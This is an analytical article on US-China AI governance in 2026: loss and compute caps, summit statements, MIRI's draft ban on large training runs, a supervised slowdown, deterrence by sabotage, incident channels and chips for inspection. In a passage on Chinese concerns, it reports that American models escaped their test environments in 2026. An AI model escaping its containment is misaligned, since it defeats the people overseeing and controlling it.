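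The record is good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved much faster in 2026, although the test sample was small. It does not reliably show how quickly a compute ceiling would have to fall. If better algorithms explain most of the change, the ceiling could have to fall faster than even the faster rate in the table.

Pachocki proposes using the loss itself as a shared measure for safety standards. AI companies could agree on a series of limits and cross each one only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Such a limit would automatically account for better algorithms, because it applies to the result of pretraining rather than to the compute used.

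A cap on loss would miss whatever happens later in training. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in pretraining, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and was far more capable. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that downloadable models with the same loss still improved about half as fast (35% to 75%) as the best downloadable models overall. If that holds for the leading American companies, which Ivanov calls far from certain, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Kaplan (2026) replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's loss record. He calls loss "an excellent research tool" but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit, and points out that it does not reflect reinforcement learning.

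A loss limit would also be harder for two rival governments to check. Inspectors would have to run an agreed test on the other country's unreleased models, and companies divide text into tokens differently, which makes their scores hard to compare. Washington and Beijing could check a limit on chips largely from the outside, but they would have to lower it every year. A limit on what models can do would last longer, but each government would have to let the other test its most valuable models.

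*Verifying International Agreements on AI* argues that no fixed limit on compute or capability is likely to hold indefinitely. It suggests supervising the most capable models closely so that governments and companies can prepare defences before the same abilities spread. If they needed more time, they could also limit chip production and perhaps the most expensive research into new algorithms. A limit on this research would be very hard to check, because much of it consists of small experiments and ideas that leave little physical trace.

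## Talks between Washington and Beijing, and the agreements proposed

By December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to hold regular talks about AI and to open a channel for warning each other about incidents. They have not agreed to limit computing power, spending or subsidies. The proposals for limits come from outside the two governments and range from a ban on large training runs to a promise to give notice of them.

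### What each government says it agreed to

The first official talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest. Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, which Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes as a mismatch. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says China saw the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on climate. The Americans treated them as a matter of national security and technology governance.

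Since then the two presidents have made four sets of statements about AI.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Beijing, May 2026 | The leaders discussed possible guardrails | The leaders agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI |
| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence" dialogue and a channel for incidents | An "AI" dialogue and a channel for incidents |
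| Shenzhen, November 2026 | "Joint guardrails", and humans involved in military decisions | Xi said AI should always remain under human control |

The Lima statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping is the clearest of the four because both governments published nearly the same sentence. It covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the warnings and advice that might lead a president to that decision, and neither side can check whether the other keeps to it. Both governments probably gave up little by agreeing to it, since neither is known to have wanted a machine to make that decision.

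After Donald Trump took office in January 2025, the second round of talks never got onto the agenda, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). The subject came up again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On his way home he said the leaders had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails". China's Foreign Ministry said they had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, wanted a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. Fudan University points out that this would constrain third parties more than the two states.

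Bessent then led the American side in talks on the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington in September. A White House official had earlier denied that any AI meeting was planned for the middle of the month, according to GDN Online's *US and China gear up for AI safety talks*. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) notes that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the same time. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchange on AI as part of trade consultations. Including AI in trade talks makes it easier to bargain over chips and safety together, but it may leave the safety questions to officials who know more about tariffs than about AI safety.

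The Washington summit produced the most formal texts. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", in which the countries would "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI". China's version is the seventh of eight results listed in its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The wording is almost identical, with two differences. The White House said the next exchange would take place *by* November, while the ministry said *in* November. The White House also said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the ministry omitted this and wrote "AI" throughout.

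Neither government said what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what each would have to tell the other. Analysts still valued the summit's working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quoted Bessent as saying that the dialogue had begun.

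Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The same day he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, which Euronews reported as a rejection of global rules in *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). Neither remark appears in the Chinese state news agency's account, which Xiong (2026) republished as *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*. In that account, Xi called for coordination so that AI "always remains under human control", and Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence.

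Xi's phrase was not a new concession. China had already used it in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023.

AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026) reports that, a day after the meeting, Bessent described an agreement that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", but moments later spoke only of "major military actions". The second, narrower wording might not cover a drone that picks its own target. The Chinese account that Xiong republished mentions no such agreement, only Xi's general call for human control. Until Beijing confirms the agreement, it is best treated as one official's account of a conversation.

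Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027 and that the dispute over AI chips remains unresolved.

### Two countries or the whole world

Trump's two statements in Shenzhen can be consistent if he wants an understanding with China but no international regulator. Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, made that distinction in September, when he supported dialogue but said it could not "be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

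China prefers a wider forum to bilateral talks. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely base. A year later, at Shanghai's annual AI conference, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them in the global South, according to Asia Times (2026). Beijing would have more allies in such an organization than in talks with Washington alone, which gives Washington an incentive to keep the talks bilateral.

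The disagreement affects how anyone could enforce a limit. An international inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would closely resemble the global governance that Kratsios rejects. The United States and China could instead inspect each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under their 1987 missile treaty. That would fit the American position better, but Beijing would have to let in American inspectors.

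### What Chinese officials and scholars want

Chinese officials support the talks. After the September summit, Beijing called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Chinese officials and scholars also give reasons for wanting AI safety that go beyond responding to American pressure.

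Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Reuters, in a report carried by ThePrint, that the Chinese side doubts whether the US regulates its most advanced models enough. The concern is fair, because the models that escaped their test environments in 2026 were American, and the accord that American companies signed in September is voluntary. China requires many public AI services to pass a security review and register with regulators, although much of that review concerns political content.

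A Tsinghua University document describes two dangers the countries share. A government could mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for a deliberate attack, and AI could help a small group make a biological weapon. Chinese scientists have gone further than their government. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, and other Chinese researchers joined Western colleagues in Beijing to call for red lines, including a ban on AI that copies or improves itself without human approval.

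The most persistent Chinese demand is for access to technology. The researchers at Fudan University call chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity". They object to the terms Washington sets for the sales it allows. Under rules from January 2026, the US government takes a share of the revenue, and the chips must pass through the United States for testing, where Chinese buyers fear they could be tampered with or fitted with hidden back doors. The researchers argue that accepting those terms could mean recognising Washington's authority over the supply chain. They expect China to keep building its own chips whatever Washington offers.

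Many Chinese commentators also distrust rules written by the country in the lead, and American officials have given them reasons to. In May Bessent said the US could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead". He also said the US would put American "best practices" and "values" into AI models and "roll those out to the world". Chen Xia, a columnist quoted by Asia Times, accuses Washington of seeking rules that would permanently disadvantage other countries. Before the September summit, Chen predicted "a handful of toothless risk management clauses" and no movement on export controls. The prediction was roughly right, and two months after the summit the US tightened the controls, just before Trump arrived in Shenzhen.

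Open models show why it matters who writes a rule. Leading Chinese companies often publish their models' weights for anyone to download, while leading American companies mostly keep theirs private. A rule to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, as Bessent wants, would therefore fall more heavily on China. The rule might still be good, since a published model cannot be recalled, but a Chinese official could reasonably ask what American companies would give up in return.

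None of these Chinese statements offers a limit on China's own compute. Beijing seems to want safety talks and fairer access first, while Washington tends to want to keep its lead whatever else it agrees to. A treaty would need terms that both governments prefer to the present arrangement. A participant in a long-running exchange between American and Chinese experts said in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) that the talks rest on "mutual interest" and not on mutual trust.

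### A ban on large training runs

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, published a draft international agreement in November 2025. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until it was safe to do so. Existing AI services could continue.

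The draft's main provisions limit the size of training runs, place AI chips under supervision, and prohibit research that would bring superintelligence closer or make cheating harder to detect. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. The table assumes, as before, that each chip achieves 40% of its full speed.

| Size of run (operations) | Rule | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 1,000 H100s |
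|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² | Allowed | Up to 18 days | Up to 7 hours |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed if declared and monitored | 18 days to 5 years | 7 hours to 29 days |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned | More than 5 years | More than 29 days |

The small cluster size makes sense because an owner of 16 unmonitored chips would need about five years to reach the limit. The limit is very low. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used around 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4 in 2022, which is 20 times the limit.

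A self-interested government would comply if it believed that superintelligence would probably destroy its builder along with everyone else. It would then gain nothing from cheating, even successfully, and would mainly want assurance that nobody else was cheating. This is the case in the earlier examples where disaster would be so bad that restraint is the best choice whatever the rival does.

Neither government appears to believe this, and MIRI acknowledges that the political will does not yet exist. A government that put the risk at 5% would see the draft as a demand to give up a valuable industry's future to avoid a danger it thought unlikely. It might sign but keep a secret programme as insurance, which the low ceiling would make easier to run. The ban on research would be even harder to enforce, and would probably face a First Amendment challenge in the United States.

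Even people who reject the draft can use it to see how much a government would have to control to be confident that nobody was building superintelligence. A looser agreement is easier to sign but gives less protection.

### A supervised slowdown

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario about a fast and dangerous race, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in 2026. AI safety researchers already used the term "Plan A". In October 2025 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had used it for what to do if governments had enough political will for a strong international agreement. The agreement would remove most of the pressure to race and allow a slowdown of perhaps ten years, with heavy investment in safety and security during that time.

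Each government would give up less under a slowdown like this than under a ban. Both would still expect to have very powerful AI, only later and with a better chance of controlling it. A government that wants the benefits of that AI therefore has a reason to comply, as long as it expects to get about as large a share of them as it would have in a race. China might prefer this to its present position, particularly if the slowdown gave it time to build better chips, and many in Washington would oppose it for the same reason.

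Such an agreement would be hard to sustain for a decade. At least two American presidential elections would fall within that time, and a new president could withdraw. Better algorithms would also keep reducing the compute needed for a given model. The table applies ten years of progress, at the two rates used earlier, to a model that needs 10²⁷ operations today.

| Efficiency gain per year | Operations needed after ten years | Compared with MIRI's draft |
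|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | Just above the ban |
| 4 times | About 10²¹ | Below the level that needs monitoring |

At the faster rate, 16 H100s could train the model in about two days. Progress might well slow if companies had fewer chips for experiments, so the lower row is probably too pessimistic. But if a ten-year slowdown began with a generous ceiling, the two governments would have to lower it greatly, restrict research, or accept that models as capable as today's best would spread widely. The slowdown would work best if they used the time to build defences against those models.

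The agreement would also need a rule for ending the slowdown. If the two countries could not agree on when AI was safe enough to continue, the more impatient one would have a strong reason to withdraw first.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose an approach that does not require either government to sign an agreement. They expect states to deter one another by threatening sabotage, which could range from covert interference with a project to an open attack on its facilities. They think the major powers are already in this position. To make it more stable, they recommend that governments make clear what would provoke a response and keep large data centres away from cities. Their strategy also includes controls to keep dangerous AI from terrorists, and investment in each country's own industry.

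A state would hold back because it expected to lose its project, and perhaps much more, if it tried to dominate the others. The argument holds even if the governments completely distrust each other. If Beijing could credibly threaten an American superintelligence project, Washington would have a reason to negotiate even if it had a large lead in chips.

The threat has to be believable, though, and that depends on what the rival can see. Suppose a government counts being dominated as a loss of 100, and expects an average loss of 40 from retaliation if it attacks another nuclear power's project. It should attack only if it thinks the project has more than a 40% chance of bringing dominance. The builder can keep its rival's estimate below that level, and so continue, by hiding its progress or spreading the work across many sites. But it could accidentally push the estimate above 40%, because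 it doesn't know what the estimate is.

Nuclear deterrence has an advantage over threats to attack a rival's AI project, because a missile attack is hard to mistake for anything else. An AI project may improve gradually, on the same machines that serve ordinary customers, so a government could attack too late to matter, or attack a project that was never meant to achieve dominance. Such threats are therefore probably more useful as a reason to negotiate than as a replacement for an agreement. They also do little to slow the construction of ordinary data centres, which governments are unlikely to attack.

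### Smaller steps

Before the September summit, Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues expected little agreement (*AI Safety*, 2026). Gewirtz and Sheehan thought neither country was ready to slow down, but that the two had plenty to discuss (*How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, 2026). Three modest steps seem possible without a treaty.

The two governments could share reports of AI incidents through the new channel once they decide what counts as an incident. Before the summit, the US proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Samm Sacks of New America, an American think tank, told Reuters that sharing observations and jointly monitoring incidents would be an important starting point.

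A government would report an accident to avoid retaliation for it. Suppose an American model breaks into a Chinese power company, and Beijing thinks an accident and a deliberate attack are equally likely. Washington would report 90% of accidents, but Beijing suspects it would also falsely claim an accident after half of all attacks. A report would then raise Beijing's estimate of the chance of an accident from 50% to only 64%. If Washington had to attach technical records that it could convincingly fake in only 5% of attacks, the estimate would rise to 95%. A hotline is much more useful if the two sides agree in advance on what evidence to send.

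The main objection is that such evidence could reveal how a model works or where a network is weak. Either government can also refuse to use a communication channel in a crisis. In February 2023, after the US shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

An agreement to give notice of large AI training runs would have a precedent in missile tests. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range launches, including the planned date and the launch and impact areas. China signed a similar agreement with Russia in 2009, and it gave Washington some warning before firing a missile into the Pacific in September 2024. So Beijing does not object in principle to giving advance notice.

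Each government could notify the other before starting any AI training run above, say, 10²⁶ operations. Washington has collected such information before, under a 2023 order by Biden that required American developers to report runs of that size until Trump revoked it in January 2025. Giving notice would not slow either country, and each would learn the other's plans. If the countries ever agreed on a ceiling, inspectors would have a list of declared runs to check.

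Satellites can detect a missile launch but not a training run, so a government could leave a run out of the notices it sends its rival. Even an honest notice could make matters worse, because a country might speed up if it learned that its rival was about to start a run ten times as large as its own. Exchanging notices is safer if the countries also share some account of their safety tests.

**Offering chips in return for inspection** is the only one of the three steps that addresses China's main demand. Around May 2026, Washington approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each. Together, these chips, as many as 750,000, could complete a run of 10²⁷ operations in less than six weeks. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of them.

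Instead of taking a share of the revenue from chip sales to China, Washington could require that the chips go to declared sites, where inspectors could count them and check that nobody was using them for a training run above an agreed size. China would get computing power that its own factories cannot yet supply. The United States would learn more about Chinese training than it can through export controls, since companies that smuggle chips or rent them abroad have every reason to hide what they do.

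Selling in stages would limit the damage from cheating. If the 750,000 chips arrived in ten equal batches and China expelled the inspectors after three, it would keep 225,000 chips and not receive the rest. The threat to stop sales would weaken as the last batch approached, but chips go out of date within a few years, so China would still risk losing access to the next generation.

American critics would object that any sale would narrow the American lead and that the US could not take the chips back. Chinese critics would object that the inspections applied only to China and that the risk of back doors remained. Beijing might also refuse because it wants Chinese customers to buy from Chinese chipmakers. The small number of H200 orders suggests that offering that chip alone may not be enough. The trade would be more attractive to China if it included newer chips or rented computing capacity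 abroad, and fairer if Chinese inspectors could visit the largest American training sites on the same terms.
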